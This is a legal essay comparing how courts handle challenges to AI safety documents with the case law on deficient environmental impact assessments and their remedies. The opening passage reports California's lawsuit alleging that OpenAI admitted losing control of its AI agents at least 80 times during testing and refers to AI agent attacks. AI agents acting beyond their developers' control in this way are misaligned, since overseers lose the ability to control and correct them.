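Bonta sued on 16 November. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that he alleges a public nuisance and violations of the Unfair Competition Law, and seeks penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each proven violation. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he also wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up its profits from them. Neither account mentions a claim for SB 53's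 much larger penalties.

The suit also shows how little an investigator may get without a court's help. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes Bonta's allegation that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted communications. His office says the company has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about those incidents. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office and published detailed technical and independent reports. No court has ruled on the allegations.

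### Documents that become public through litigation

Once a US lawsuit gets past its early stages, each side can normally require the other to hand over relevant documents. The public doesn't see most of them, because parties usually exchange sensitive material under a protective order. A document is more likely to become public when a party files it to support an argument or uses it at trial, although a judge can still seal it.

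Florida and a coalition of campaign groups have both used evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a non-profit to a for-profit structure. At the trial in May 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, read entries from his personal diary to the jury. A few weeks later, Florida quoted a diary entry in its complaint as evidence that executives had put profit ahead of the company's original mission. According to the Economic Security Project, the coalition cited the trial evidence when it asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to revisit his agreement with OpenAI on its restructuring.

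The public saw the diary, which was not a safety document, only because Musk had the money and a legal right to sue. Companies can use the same powers against their critics. During the Musk case, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode and the Midas Project, which Calvin called intimidation. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that the company wanted the Midas Project's communications with journalists, lawmakers and former OpenAI employees. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it wanted to find out whether competitors were backing the groups. A small organisation that accuses a developer may therefore have to pay lawyers even if it never goes to court itself.

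British courts can give outsiders access to documents from other people's cases. In *Cape v Dring* (2019), a support group for asbestos victims wanted documents from a trial about what a manufacturer had known of the dangers, in a case that had settled before judgment. The UK Supreme Court held that judges can let a non-party see documents placed before them if this would advance open justice and the benefit outweighs any harm. A researcher could use that ruling to request a safety case, but only after someone else had brought a claim in which the document mattered.

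### Direct and individual concern in the EU

The EU courts in Luxembourg review what EU institutions do, so they can't annul a company's decision to release a model. If the Commission made a formal decision about a developer, the developer could challenge it. Anyone else would normally have to show that the decision was of direct and individual concern to them.

In *Plaumann v Commission* (1963), the Court of Justice held that a decision is of individual concern to a claimant only if some special attribute or circumstance singles them out as it would the decision's addressee. Plaumann imported clementines and objected when the Commission refused to let Germany lower the duty on them. He lost because anyone could become a clementine importer. The test is harder to meet when a decision harms more people. Families from Europe, Kenya and Fiji lost a case about EU climate targets on this ground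 in *Carvalho v Parliament and Council* (2021), although they described how climate change was affecting each of them.

If the AI Office accepts a weak Model Report, there may be no decision to challenge, but the EU treaties also allow a claim for failure to act. The claimant must first ask the institution to act. If it doesn't define its position within two months, the claimant has two more months to sue. The institution must have had a duty to act, and the act must be one that the claimant could have challenged. The AI Act says that the Commission "may" request information, evaluate a model or restrict it, so a resident who wants an investigation would probably fail to meet either condition.

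Environmental groups have wider rights. Article 9(2) of the Aarhus Convention lets recognised environmental organisations challenge permits for major projects without proving that they were harmed themselves. Regulation 1367/2006 lets a group ask an EU institution to review an act that breaches environmental law, and then challenge the reply in the General Court. The group must be independent and non-profit, have environmental protection as its main aim, and have existed for more than two years.

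The EU extended this procedure in 2021, after the convention's compliance committee found that access to EU courts was too narrow. Individuals can now use it if they show that a breach affects their rights more directly than those of the general public. Alternatively, they can collect the support of 4,000 people from at least five member states, with at least 250 from each. A legislature could adapt the signature rule to AI, where the risk may be widespread and affect no individual more directly than others.

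The regulation is unlikely to help a critic of an AI safety document. Its definition of environmental law includes legislation that contributes to protecting human health, and the AI Act's aims include protecting both health and the environment. A lawyer could therefore argue that the AI Act counts as environmental law, but the claimant would still need a decision or an unlawful omission by the AI Office to challenge.

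National courts may be more useful. The EU's Representative Actions Directive lets approved consumer organisations seek an injunction against a company that breaks certain EU laws, without proving that any consumer has lost money. The AI Act is now one of those laws. But a developer would probably object that the Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models, and the Court of Justice might have to decide whether that bars consumer organisations from suing.

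### Sufficient interest in the UK

In England and Wales, a person seeking judicial review must have a "sufficient interest" in the matter. In 1993 a court gave Greenpeace standing to contest a permit for the Sellafield nuclear site, noting its expertise and its roughly 2,500 supporters in the area. In 2022 the High Court let the Runnymede Trust, a race equality charity, challenge how ministers had made pandemic appointments, but held that the Good Law Project, a campaign group with very broad aims, lacked standing. An organisation that specialises in AI safety would resemble the successful claimants.

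A claimant in England would have trouble finding anything to challenge. Judicial review covers public bodies and, since *R v Panel on Take-overs and Mergers, ex parte Datafin* (1987), private bodies that perform public functions. A company releasing its own product is not performing a public function. The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government department, but it does not license models, and developers can release them whatever it finds.

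Costs also deter claimants, because the loser usually pays the winner's legal fees. In environmental cases covered by the Aarhus Convention, the starting limit on what a losing claimant pays is £5,000 for an individual and £10,000 for an organisation. AI safety claims have no equivalent limit.

### One system card in California, Brussels and London

In the invented system card described earlier, the developer states that its safeguards refused most harmful requests. Suppose the developer also promised in its framework to retest any repaired safeguard before release, and a former employee reveals that nobody did. A resident who has never used the model and a campaign group with five staff both want a court to order a correction.

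In California, the broken promise violates SB 53, and the Attorney General could sue over it. The resident could not sue, because she has lost no money. If she had bought a subscription because of the card, she might have a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, but she would have to show that she relied on it. The campaign group could say that two of its staff had dropped other work to warn hospitals about the untested safeguard. It would then have an arguable case for an injunction, as long as a court agreed that the Unfair Competition Law lets private groups sue over a breach of SB 53.

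In Brussels, the employee and the group could both write to the AI Office, which already holds the full Model Report and could check the employee's account against it. If the Office did nothing, probably neither would have standing in the EU courts in Luxembourg. The group could go to a Belgian court if it had approval to bring consumer claims. A small AI safety organisation is unlikely to have that approval, so it might persuade an established consumer association to sue instead. The association would do better to challenge the risk assessment than the system card, because the AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but does not require them to publish a card.

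In London, the group would probably have a sufficient interest, and even the resident might. But no UK statute required the developer to keep its promise, and no public body approved the release. Consumer law would be a better route. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company that misleads consumers, and approved consumer bodies can make a "super-complaint" about a market that harms consumers. The authority must publish a reasoned response within 90 days, but it doesn't have to order the developer to correct the card.

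## How do courts decide that an environmental impact assessment is deficient?

Unlike most critics of an AI safety document, people who challenge an environmental permit usually have a right to sue and a public authority's decision for the court to review. The parties then argue over whether the authority's environmental impact assessment was good enough. Judges readily fault an authority for skipping a required step or keeping relevant papers from the public, but seldom because a claimant disputes its scientific forecast.

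Courts disagree most about scope, meaning how far along a chain of consequences an assessment must go. In 2024 and 2025, the highest courts of the United Kingdom and the United States reached opposite conclusions in similar cases about whether the assessment of an oil project must cover the effects of other people refining and burning the oil.

### What a court examines

An assessment passes through several stages, and an authority can go wrong at any of them. A court may have to decide:

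- whether the law required an assessment at all
- whether the authority drew its scope correctly
- whether it left out a significant effect or a realistic alternative
- whether the public could see the relevant material in time to comment
- whether the authority answered serious objections

A missing assessment is the easiest defect to prove. In *Berkeley v Secretary of State for the Environment* (2000), a minister had approved the redevelopment of Fulham Football Club's ground in London without considering whether the project needed an environmental impact assessment. The government argued that a public inquiry had gathered much the same information. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected this because the public was entitled to find the information in one accessible document rather than piece it together from scattered papers.

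Judges decide for themselves whether an authority followed the required procedure, but on technical questions they ask only whether its view was reasonable. They can settle most procedural questions from the file, such as whether a county published the noise study for a quarry before the deadline for comments. Deciding whether the study predicted the noise correctly requires knowledge of acoustics, and the county has experts to advise it while the judge usually doesn't. On such questions, US courts ask whether the decision was "arbitrary and capricious", and English courts ask whether any reasonable authority could have made it. EU law requires countries to let people challenge both the procedure and the substance of a decision, but largely lets national courts decide how closely to review it.

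An omission may be a skipped step, or it may reflect a technical judgement that the effect was too small or too remote to matter. Claimants have a much better chance if they persuade the judge that it was a skipped step.

### Robertson: informed decisions, not wise ones

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires US federal agencies to prepare an environmental impact statement (EIS), the American equivalent of an EIA report, before they build, fund or approve certain projects with significant environmental effects. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Supreme Court considered what an agency must do about the harm it finds.

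The US Forest Service studied a plan for a 16-lift ski area in a Washington State valley used by a migratory deer herd, and recommended a permit. Four environmental organisations objected that its environmental impact statement (EIS) lacked a fully developed plan for reducing the harm, according to HistoryLink, an online encyclopedia of the state's history. Much of the harm would come from building that the resort might attract nearby. Nobody knew how much there would be, so the Forest Service mostly suggested steps that state and local governments could take, according to *Case Law Details*, a summary from AASHTO, an association of state transport officials.

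An appeals court held that the Forest Service had to produce a complete plan for reducing harm and analyse the worst case. The Supreme Court disagreed on both points. An environmental impact statement must discuss ways of reducing harm in enough detail for readers to judge the likely damage, but the agency does not have to adopt any of them. The Council on Environmental Quality's *2000 NEPA Caselaw* quotes the Court as saying that NEPA "prohibits uninformed rather than unwise agency action". The Court added that the Forest Service could lawfully have approved the resort even if it had expected to lose the entire deer herd.

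Under the Court's ruling on worst cases, agencies still had to discuss some unlikely catastrophes. Federal rules had once required a worst-case analysis when important information was missing. In 1986 the White House replaced this with a duty to discuss unlikely catastrophes that had credible scientific support, and the Court accepted the change. That duty ended with the rest of the White House's NEPA regulations in 2025.

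The Forest Service's victory in the Supreme Court did not establish that its whole environmental impact statement was adequate. In the order that followed, *Methow Valley Citizens Council v. Regional Forester, Etc* (1989), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit noted that nobody had challenged its other rulings on the statement and that the Supreme Court had not considered them.

### Baltimore Gas: predictions that nobody can check yet

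Judges defer most to an agency when it forecasts something nobody can yet observe. The main authority for this is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council Inc* (1983).

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission drew up a table of the environmental effects of fuelling a typical reactor for one year and disposing of the waste. Licensing boards had to use the table for every new plant. In it, the Commission assumed that no radioactive material would escape once the waste was sealed in a salt formation several hundred metres underground.

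The commission admitted that this zero was uncertain. A geological fault, a meteor strike or digging might let water into the site, and the water could carry radioactive material out. But the boards could not weigh this uncertainty when deciding whether to license a particular plant. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued. The appeals court ruled in its favour because NEPA requires an agency to let significant risks influence its decisions, and this risk could not influence any licensing decision.

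The Supreme Court reversed that ruling by eight votes to none. Justice O'Connor agreed that significant risks must be able to affect a decision, but held that the commission could consider this risk once for all plants, since they would all send their waste to the same site. She noted that the zero was only one figure in the table and that other figures probably overstated the harm. For example, the commission had assumed that all the radioactive gases in the spent fuel would escape before the site was sealed. She added that the commission was making predictions "at the frontiers of science", where a court must generally be "at its most deferential".

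This deference depended on the commission's openness. The commission had described the main ways the site could fail, explained why it thought them unlikely, and referred readers to more detailed staff studies. Its defence would have been much weaker if it had published the figure of zero without explanation.

The Court also did not need to decide whether the commission's forecast was sound, because the environmental group had not disputed that zero release was the most likely outcome. The group objected only to keeping the uncertainty from the licensing boards. One commissioner, Gilinsky, had been more critical and thought the agency should ask openly whether to license any reactors while the waste problem remained unsolved, instead of hiding its answer in a table of numbers. The United States still has no permanent site for spent fuel from commercial reactors, so nobody has been able to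 test the zero-release assumption.

### Seven County: an 88-mile railway and the oil it would carry

The Uinta Basin, mostly in northeastern Utah, contains large reserves of waxy crude oil, which producers move over mountain passes in heated tanker trucks. In 2020 a group of seven Utah counties asked the Surface Transportation Board, the federal agency that approves new railways, for permission to build an 88-mile line connecting the basin to the national rail network.

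The board published a draft EIS, held six public meetings and collected more than 1,900 comments. Its final statement covered the railway's effects on wetlands, air quality and wildlife, among other things. The board also recognised that the line could lead to more oil drilling in the basin and more refining on the Gulf Coast. It did not fully analyse these effects, but it estimated that the extra oil could produce between 0.04% and 0.1% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. It approved the line in December 2021.

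A Colorado county and several environmental groups sued. The federal appeals court in Washington, DC held that the extra drilling and refining were reasonably foreseeable and that the board should have examined them more thoroughly. It set aside the approval and the environmental impact statement.

In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), all eight participating U.S. Supreme Court justices voted to reverse that ruling but split five to three on the reasons. Justice Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that judges must give agencies "substantial deference" and should not interfere with choices within a "broad zone of reasonableness".

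According to the majority, a court decides what NEPA means by a "detailed" EIS. But which details a particular EIS needs is mainly a question of fact, so the court defers to the agency. The agency has similar freedom to judge which effects are significant, which alternatives are feasible and how far to follow a project's indirect effects. The court checks that the agency addressed the project's environmental consequences and the feasible alternatives, and that its final decision was reasonable and reasonably explained.

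Kavanaugh wrote that the board did not have to study drilling and refining because they were separate projects that other people would carry out, and because the board had no power to regulate them. He accepted that a project's own effects can count even when they occur far away, as when run-off enters a river and harms fish miles downstream. But an agency building a road need not assess a housing estate that someone might later build beside it, even if the estate is foreseeable.

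Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, agreed with the result on narrower grounds. Railways must by law carry any goods on reasonable request, so in her view the board could not have rejected the line because of what others would do with the oil, and studying those effects could not have changed its decision. She relied on *Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen* (2004), in which an agency did not have to assess pollution from Mexican trucks because the president, not the agency, had decided to let them in. On her approach, an agency that can refuse a project because of its wider effects has a broader duty to study them. Under the majority's rule, even that agency may leave out the effects of separate projects, as long as its choice of what to study is reasonable.

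The majority also wrote that a flawed EIS does not necessarily require a court to set aside the project's approval, at least when there is no reason to believe that a fuller EIS might have led the agency to reject the project. The Court didn't need this point to decide the case, because it had found the EIS adequate, but lower courts usually follow such guidance.

Lawyers disagree about how much of this was new. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) leaves open whether the Court clarified the existing standard, modified it or announced a new one. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a commentary on the case by attorneys at the Pacific Legal Foundation, which campaigns for property rights, points out that the Supreme Court has never ruled in favour of a NEPA challenge. The attorneys think the ruling was new in decisively rejecting the closer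 scrutiny that lower courts had applied. This matters because lower courts decide nearly all NEPA cases.

Other commentators are more critical. Glicksman, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, contrasts this deference with the Court's growing hostility to federal agencies, as in its 2024 decision in *Loper Bright* to stop deferring to their interpretations of statutes. The majority answered that *Loper Bright* concerned the meaning of laws, whereas the contents of an EIS are mostly a matter of fact and judgement. That distinction is coherent, but it lets the agency make the final decision on most of what claimants complain about. Lazarus (2025), in *Repealing Environmental Law's Magna Carta*, argues that the justices eroded NEPA's requirements, and that amendments Congress passed in 2023 seem to have helped persuade them. Those amendments generally limit an EIS to 150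 pages and two years' work.

### Križan: a planning decision kept from residents

European courts have been stricter when an authority withholds the documents that people need to take part. In 2006 a planning authority in Bratislava, Slovakia, issued a decision on the location of a landfill at Pezinok. When the environment inspectorate began considering a permit, residents asked to see that decision. The inspectorate granted the permit without publishing the planning decision. On an administrative appeal, a higher body published the decision and confirmed the permit.

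The residents went to court, and Slovakia's Supreme Court asked the EU Court of Justice what EU law required. According to the EU court's press release on the case, known as *Križan*, *Judgment in Case C-416/10* (2013), the planning decision was relevant to the permit because it contained information about the landfill's environmental impact, the conditions imposed on the developer, earlier objections and the authority's reasons. The public was therefore entitled to see it from the start of the procedure.

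In the operative part of *C 416/10 / Judgment*, the CJEU ruled that national authorities could not refuse access to the planning decision on grounds of commercial or industrial confidentiality. The Court accepted that part of such a decision might, in exceptional cases, contain confidential business information, but the residents had received none of it. They did not have to show that the document would have made their argument succeed.

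The Court did allow the authorities to correct the mistake during the administrative appeal, provided that every option was still open and the public could still influence the result. Publishing a document after the authority has effectively made up its mind would not meet this condition.

*Križan* concerned a pollution permit under a directive other than the EIA Directive. But the Court relied on the Aarhus Convention, whose rules on participation underlie both directives.

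### Altrip: who must show that the defect mattered?

An authority that admits a procedural mistake can still argue that it would have made the same decision without it. In *Gemeinde Altrip v Land Rheinland-Pfalz* (C-72/12, 2013), the Court of Justice decided who has to prove whether the mistake affected the decision.

A German authority approved a flood-retention scheme covering more than 320 hectares beside the Rhine. The municipality of Altrip and two others with land in the area claimed that the EIA was inadequate. German law at the time let claimants challenge an approval if the authority had done no assessment, but not if the assessment was defective. The Court rejected this limit because it would have made the rules on public participation largely ineffective.

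German courts also expected claimants to show a real possibility that the authority would have decided differently without the defect. That is difficult for a resident, who must show how officials would have reacted to information they never gathered. The Court of Justice held that national courts may disregard a defect that made no difference to the decision, but may not place any of the burden of proof on the claimant. They must rely on evidence from the developer or the authority and on the rest of the file. They must also consider how serious the defect was, particularly whether it deprived the public of a guaranteed chance to obtain information and take part.

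A claimant in the United States is in a weaker position after *Seven County*. The majority did not say who must show reason to believe that a better EIS might have changed the outcome, but in practice the claimant will usually have to. If nobody can tell what the agency would have done with a better EIS, a US court will therefore probably let the project stand, whereas an EU court should not dismiss the defect as harmless.

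### Blewett and Finch: an imperfect statement and a missing effect

English courts do not expect an environmental statement, the developer's report in a British EIA, to be complete. In *R (Blewett) v Derbyshire County Council* (2003), a claimant challenged permission for a landfill site, arguing among other things that the statement lacked required information. Mr Justice Sullivan rejected that argument. He said it was unrealistic to expect full information from the developer at the outset, and that the regulations allow for gaps, which consultation helps to fill. In his view, a statement would fail only if it was so poor that nobody could reasonably call it an environmental statement, and he expected few such cases.

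The House of Lords approved this approach in 2008, and judges have cited it often since. It reflects a sensible view of consultation, since the council bases its decision on both the developer's statement and everything other people submit. But it relies partly on the public to find gaps in the statement. If nobody with the right expertise reads the statement, a gap may remain, and a court will probably not intervene because of it.

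*R (Finch) v Surrey County Council* (2024) shows a limit to this tolerance. A company wanted to drill four more wells at an oil site near Horley. Its environmental statement estimated the project's greenhouse gas emissions at about 140,000 tonnes, counting only those released at the site. Burning the oil would release roughly 10 million tonnes, about 70 times as much. The council accepted the statement and approved the project, and Sarah Finch, a local campaigner, sued.

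The UK Supreme Court ruled for her by three votes to two. Lord Leggatt, for the majority, asked whether the emissions from burning the oil were effects of the project, and treated this as a question of law. Everyone agreed that if the company extracted the oil, someone would inevitably burn it. He therefore held that the emissions were effects of the project, and that the council had no discretion to decide otherwise. If the answer depended on each council's judgement, two councils could lawfully reach opposite conclusions about identical wells. The need to refine the oil first made no difference.

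The majority set a limit so that assessments would not be endless. A factory that makes steel or car parts may contribute to emissions from many later products, but no one can say in advance what those products will be or how people will use them. Crude oil was easier because its eventual use was known and the emissions were simple to estimate.

Lord Sales, dissenting with Lord Richards, thought that emissions from burning the oil elsewhere were not legally effects of the project. He saw them as a matter for national climate policy, which a county council was poorly placed to assess through individual planning applications. The objection is serious because a council can't decide how much oil the country should use. The majority answered that an assessment informs the decision and the public debate but does not determine the outcome. Surrey could have published the 10 million tonne figure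 and still approved the wells.

*Finch* and *Blewett* are consistent. Consultation could in theory fill a gap in the Derbyshire environmental statement in *Blewett*, but in *Finch* Surrey had treated the emissions from burning the oil as outside the assessment, so further comments about them would have made little difference.

*Finch* conflicts with *Seven County*, although the facts differ in two ways. The Surrey company would have extracted the oil itself, while the Utah railway would only have carried it. Surrey could also refuse planning permission on environmental grounds, whereas the US board had no power to reject a railway because of its cargo. On Sotomayor's reasoning, this second difference might have been enough for Finch to win. The two majorities disagree more fundamentally about who decides whether a known consequence counts as an effect of the project. In Britain, this can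 be a question of law with one right answer. In the United States, the agency usually decides which effects to consider, and the court asks only whether its decision was reasonable.

### Save Lamu: meetings held before the study

An authority can hold many public meetings and still fail to consult the public properly. In 2016 Kenya's National Environment Management Authority licensed a coal power station of about 1,050 megawatts near Lamu Old Town, a coastal World Heritage site. Save Lamu, a community group, and five other appellants challenged the licence before the National Environmental Tribunal, which hears appeals against such decisions.

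In *Save Lamu v National Environmental Management Authority* (2019), the developer relied on a series of meetings with residents. Kenyan regulations required public meetings to explain the project's predicted effects and receive comments. The tribunal found that the developer's meetings were introductory at best, because they took place before it had completed its study. Residents had heard about the project but not about its predicted effects or how the company intended to deal with them. The tribunal cancelled the licence, holding that even a long and impressive report could not support it without such meetings. It also criticised the failure to take account of Kenya's new Climate Change Act.

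The tribunal reached its conclusion on participation by comparing the dates and contents of the meetings with what the regulations required, so it did not have to decide how much pollution the plant would cause. The same approach would detect a consultation that closed before the authority published its main evidence.

### When objections go unanswered

The US Supreme Court has also held, in *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1978), that objectors who take part must explain their position clearly enough to alert the agency to it. Opponents of a nuclear plant in Michigan complained that regulators had not properly considered energy conservation as an alternative, but they had raised the idea without showing how conservation could replace the plant. The Court repeated this principle five years later in *Baltimore Gas*, and noted that the challengers had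 not identified any case in which a licensing board had excluded evidence about health effects.

An assessment is harder to defend when experts have made specific criticisms of it. In *Standing Rock Sioux Tribe v. Army Corps of Engineers* (2021), the federal appeals court in Washington, DC reviewed an oil pipeline's crossing under a lake in North Dakota. The Corps had approved the crossing after a short assessment, without a full EIS. Experts for the tribes had questioned how quickly the operator would detect a leak, how winter conditions would affect the response and how much oil could escape. The court found that the Corps had replied to these criticisms without resolving them, and held that the Corps had to prepare an EIS.

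The judges checked whether the agency's replies dealt with the particular weaknesses the experts had identified, without choosing between rival estimates of the size of a spill. Under *Seven County*, a court would probably accept a weaker reply, as long as it was reasonable. An agency that ignored a well-supported criticism would still risk losing, because it would struggle to show that it had reasonably explained its decision.

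The last column of the table gives a rough assessment based on these cases, not a success rate.

| Defect | Case | How readily courts find it |
|---|---|---|
| No assessment where the law may require one | *Berkeley* | Readily, if the authority never considered whether it needed one |
| Scope too narrow | *Finch* (defect found), *Seven County* (none found) | Fairly readily in the UK if the question is one of law, rarely in the United States since 2025 |
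| Too little detail about an effect the authority did consider | *Blewett* | Rarely, because the authority judges how much it needs |
| No firm plan for reducing the harm | *Robertson* | Rarely under NEPA, provided the agency discusses the options in reasonable detail |
| Realistic alternative left out | *Vermont Yankee* (no defect found) | Seldom, unless an objector has explained why the alternative is realistic |
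| Scientific forecast wrong or too optimistic | *Baltimore Gas* (no defect found) | Very rarely, provided the agency discloses the uncertainty |
| Relevant document withheld from the public | *Križan* | Readily in the EU, unless the authority releases it while every option is still open |
| Consultation held before the study was ready | *Save Lamu* | Readily, because the dates are easy to check |
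| Serious expert objections left unresolved | *Standing Rock* | Sometimes, if the criticism is specific, but probably less often since *Seven County* |

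## What follows when a court finds an environmental assessment deficient?

A project can go ahead unchanged even after a claimant proves that its environmental assessment was deficient. The court will normally require the authority to correct the assessment, but must also decide whether the project can continue in the meantime. Judges often let it continue if stopping it would do serious harm. Even if the court cancels the approval, the authority can usually approve the same project again after a better assessment.

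### The remedies and how courts choose

A court can cancel the approval, which is called vacatur in the United States and annulment in most of Europe. The project then has no legal basis until the authority makes a new decision. In 2024, the High Court in London ruled that the government had unlawfully granted permission for a coal mine in Cumbria. Ministers had already stopped defending the permission because of the *Finch* ruling, according to The Ecologist's *Cumbrian coal mine ruled unlawful*.

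A court can return the decision for correction but leave the approval in force, which is called remand without vacatur. It can also issue an injunction, for example to stop a company from felling trees.

Under the US Administrative Procedure Act, courts "set aside" unlawful decisions, so vacatur has traditionally been the default. *Breaking the NEPA Litigation Doom Loop* (2026), from IFP, a think tank that wants faster construction, describes the two factors from *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993) that judges use to decide whether to depart from it. Judges consider how serious the error is, and so how much doubt it casts on the agency's choice, and how much disruption vacatur would cause. Both factors would favour leaving a permit in force if the agency had failed to answer one minor comment about a hospital that is now open, but would favour vacatur if it had never studied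 the flood risk from a dam that nobody had started to build.

In *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), the Supreme Court held that a breach of NEPA does not automatically justify an injunction. The claimant must show irreparable harm that money could not compensate for, and the judge must consider the hardship to each side and the public interest.

### Projects that continued during the correction

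In August 2024, the federal appeals court in Washington, DC vacated approvals for gas export terminals planned near Brownsville, Texas, because of defects in the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's environmental review. After a rehearing, in *City of Port Isabel v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (March 2025), it left the approvals in force while the commission made corrections. Danko, Hernandez and Wagner, in *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*, explain that the commission had already studied the projects extensively. The court concluded that the commission's errors did not justify disrupting the projects and their planning. The same judges reached opposite results seven months apart, so a developer can't easily predict the remedy even when it knows what the errors are.

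IFP describes a power line across the James River in Virginia that Dominion Energy switched on in February 2019, three days before the same appeals court vacated its permit. The court held that the Army Corps of Engineers should have studied the line's effects more thoroughly. Opponents argued that the 17 steel towers in the river had to come down.

The appeals court later amended its order and left the remedy to a trial judge, who let the power line keep running during the new review. Demolishing it would have cost tens of millions of dollars and left about 600,000 people without reliable power. The judge's decision avoided that absurd result, but it probably also removed much of the pressure to finish the review. The Corps had still not finished it in February 2026, when the line had been running for seven years and a study of where to put it was of little use.

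### Wells: a quarry without an assessment

EU law requires authorities to remedy the breach but largely lets national courts decide how. The leading case is the CJEU's *Wells* (2004). Delena Wells lived on a road between the two halves of Conygar Quarry in England. The quarry had permission dating from 1947 but had long been dormant when she bought her house in 1984. Its owners later applied to reopen it, and in 1997 the government imposed 54 conditions. Neither the government nor the local authority considered whether the quarry needed an environmental impact assessment (EIA).

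Wells asked the government to revoke or modify the permission. The government refused and argued in court that she was trying to use an EU directive to take away the owners' rights. The Court of Justice held that the duty to arrange an assessment belonged to the state. Wells could therefore rely on the directive, even though the owners might have to stop work while they waited for the result.

The Court held that authorities must do everything within their powers to remedy a missing assessment, which can include revoking or suspending the permission. If national law doesn't allow that, the claimant can accept compensation instead. National procedures may differ, but they must not make the remedy excessively difficult to obtain or treat EU claims worse than similar domestic ones.

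### Doel: from annulment to the final outcome

The Doel case concerned two Belgian nuclear reactors, Doel 1 and Doel 2, which a 2003 law required to close in 2015. That year parliament gave them about ten more years without an environmental assessment or public participation, although the extension involved works costing €700 million. The reactors could not easily stop while the government corrected this mistake. Two environmental associations asked Belgium's Constitutional Court to annul the extension, and it referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

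The CJEU held in its *Judgment in Case C-411/17* (2019) that Belgium's parliament should have had the assessment before it adopted the law. The Court allowed Belgium to do the assessment late, provided that national rules do not let developers avoid the ordinary requirement and that the late assessment covers damage already done as well as future effects.

A national court could also leave the law in force temporarily, but only to prevent a genuine and serious threat to the electricity supply that Belgium could not avoid by other means, such as importing power. Even then, the law could stay in force only as long as strictly necessary to correct the breach.

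On 5 March 2020 the Constitutional Court annulled the extension but kept it in force until parliament replaced it, or until 31 December 2022 at the latest. *Extension of Doel 1 and Doel 2 is illegitimate*, by the law firm Altius, explains that the judges considered reserve capacity and imports but found them insufficient. According to *Court ruling could close Doel nuclear reactors earlier* in The Brussels Times, the reactors would have had to close if parliament had missed the deadline.

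The government then carried out the assessment and consulted people in Belgium and neighbouring countries. Lavrysen, the Constitutional Court's president, records 9,552 responses in *Case C-411/17, Inter-Environnement Wallonie and Bond Beter Leefmilieu Vlaanderen*. But in the bill it sent to the Belgian Chamber of Representatives, the government reported that the extension could have no significant effect on the environment. The chamber passed the bill on 6 October 2022 (*Projet de loi modifiant la loi du 31 janvier 2003*, 2022).

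The assessment therefore changed the paperwork without affecting the decision. Belga News Agency's *Life extension of Belgian nuclear reactors Doel 1 & 2 approved* notes that neither reactor had shut down in the meantime. The annulled law allowed Doel 1 to run until 15 February 2025 and Doel 2 until 1 December that year. Doel 1 closed on 14 February, according to Electrabel's *Final shutdown of Doel 1* (2025), and Doel 2 closed on 30 November, according to Enerdata's *Belgium permanently shuts down its 445 MW Doel 2 nuclear reactor*.

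An assessment in 2015 might not have changed the decision either, but the government could at least have refused the extension before anyone spent money on it. By 2021, the reactors had been running under the new dates for years, and the country had come to depend on them.

The judgment affected how Belgium handled its next extension, for the Doel 4 and Tihange 3 reactors. The economy ministry, FPS Economy, cites the 2020 ruling as a reason for assessing that project's environmental effects before it was approved. The ministry consulted the public from March to May 2023 and notified countries within 1,000 kilometres. The public could therefore comment before parliament voted in April 2024, although the government had already approved a preliminary draft of the law and so had a preferred outcome. The extension went ahead.

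### When a late assessment leads to a refusal

A corrected assessment can end a project. In *Case C-215/06 Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (2008), the CJEU rejected an Irish system that routinely let developers seek permission after starting work. The Court said late approval could be available only in exceptional circumstances, because developers would otherwise have a reason to build first and hope that officials would accept the result.

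One of the projects in that case was a wind farm at Derrybrien, in County Galway, where construction had caused a large landslide in 2003. Ireland still failed to arrange a proper assessment, and in 2019 the Court fined it €5 million, plus €15,000 a day until it complied. The operator later applied for retrospective permission. Ireland's planning board refused the application in 2022 and the wind farm closed, about 14 years after the first judgment.

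Two cases, Doel and Derrybrien, can't show how often a late assessment changes a decision, but they suggest that the authority's freedom to refuse approval matters at least as much as the quality of the new assessment. Belgium had told its Constitutional Court that it needed the reactors, whereas closing one wind farm did not threaten Ireland's electricity supply.

### An injunction against forest thinning

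Stopping a project can itself harm the environment. Breakthrough Institute's *The Procedural Hangover* describes the Smokey Project, a plan to thin trees and use controlled fire on about 7,000 acres of forest in California. The US Forest Service approved the project in 2012, and an environmental group sued in 2013 over the threat to the northern spotted owl. In February 2017 a judge found that the Forest Service had not properly examined the effects on the owl or a reasonable range of alternatives. He stopped the project until the agency supplied more information.

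The judge lifted the injunction in March 2018, and an appeals court upheld that decision in June 2019. In 2020, before substantial work had begun, California's largest recorded wildfire burned the whole project area.

The Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank that wants to reform NEPA, thinks the delay probably harmed the owl more than the project would have, but accepts that nobody can determine how much the delay contributed to the fire. The injunction lasted about 13 months and ended more than two years before the fire. The Forest Service may have been waiting for the appeal to end, but it ended in 2019, so the lawsuit probably doesn't explain the whole delay.

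### How often agencies win, and how long cases take

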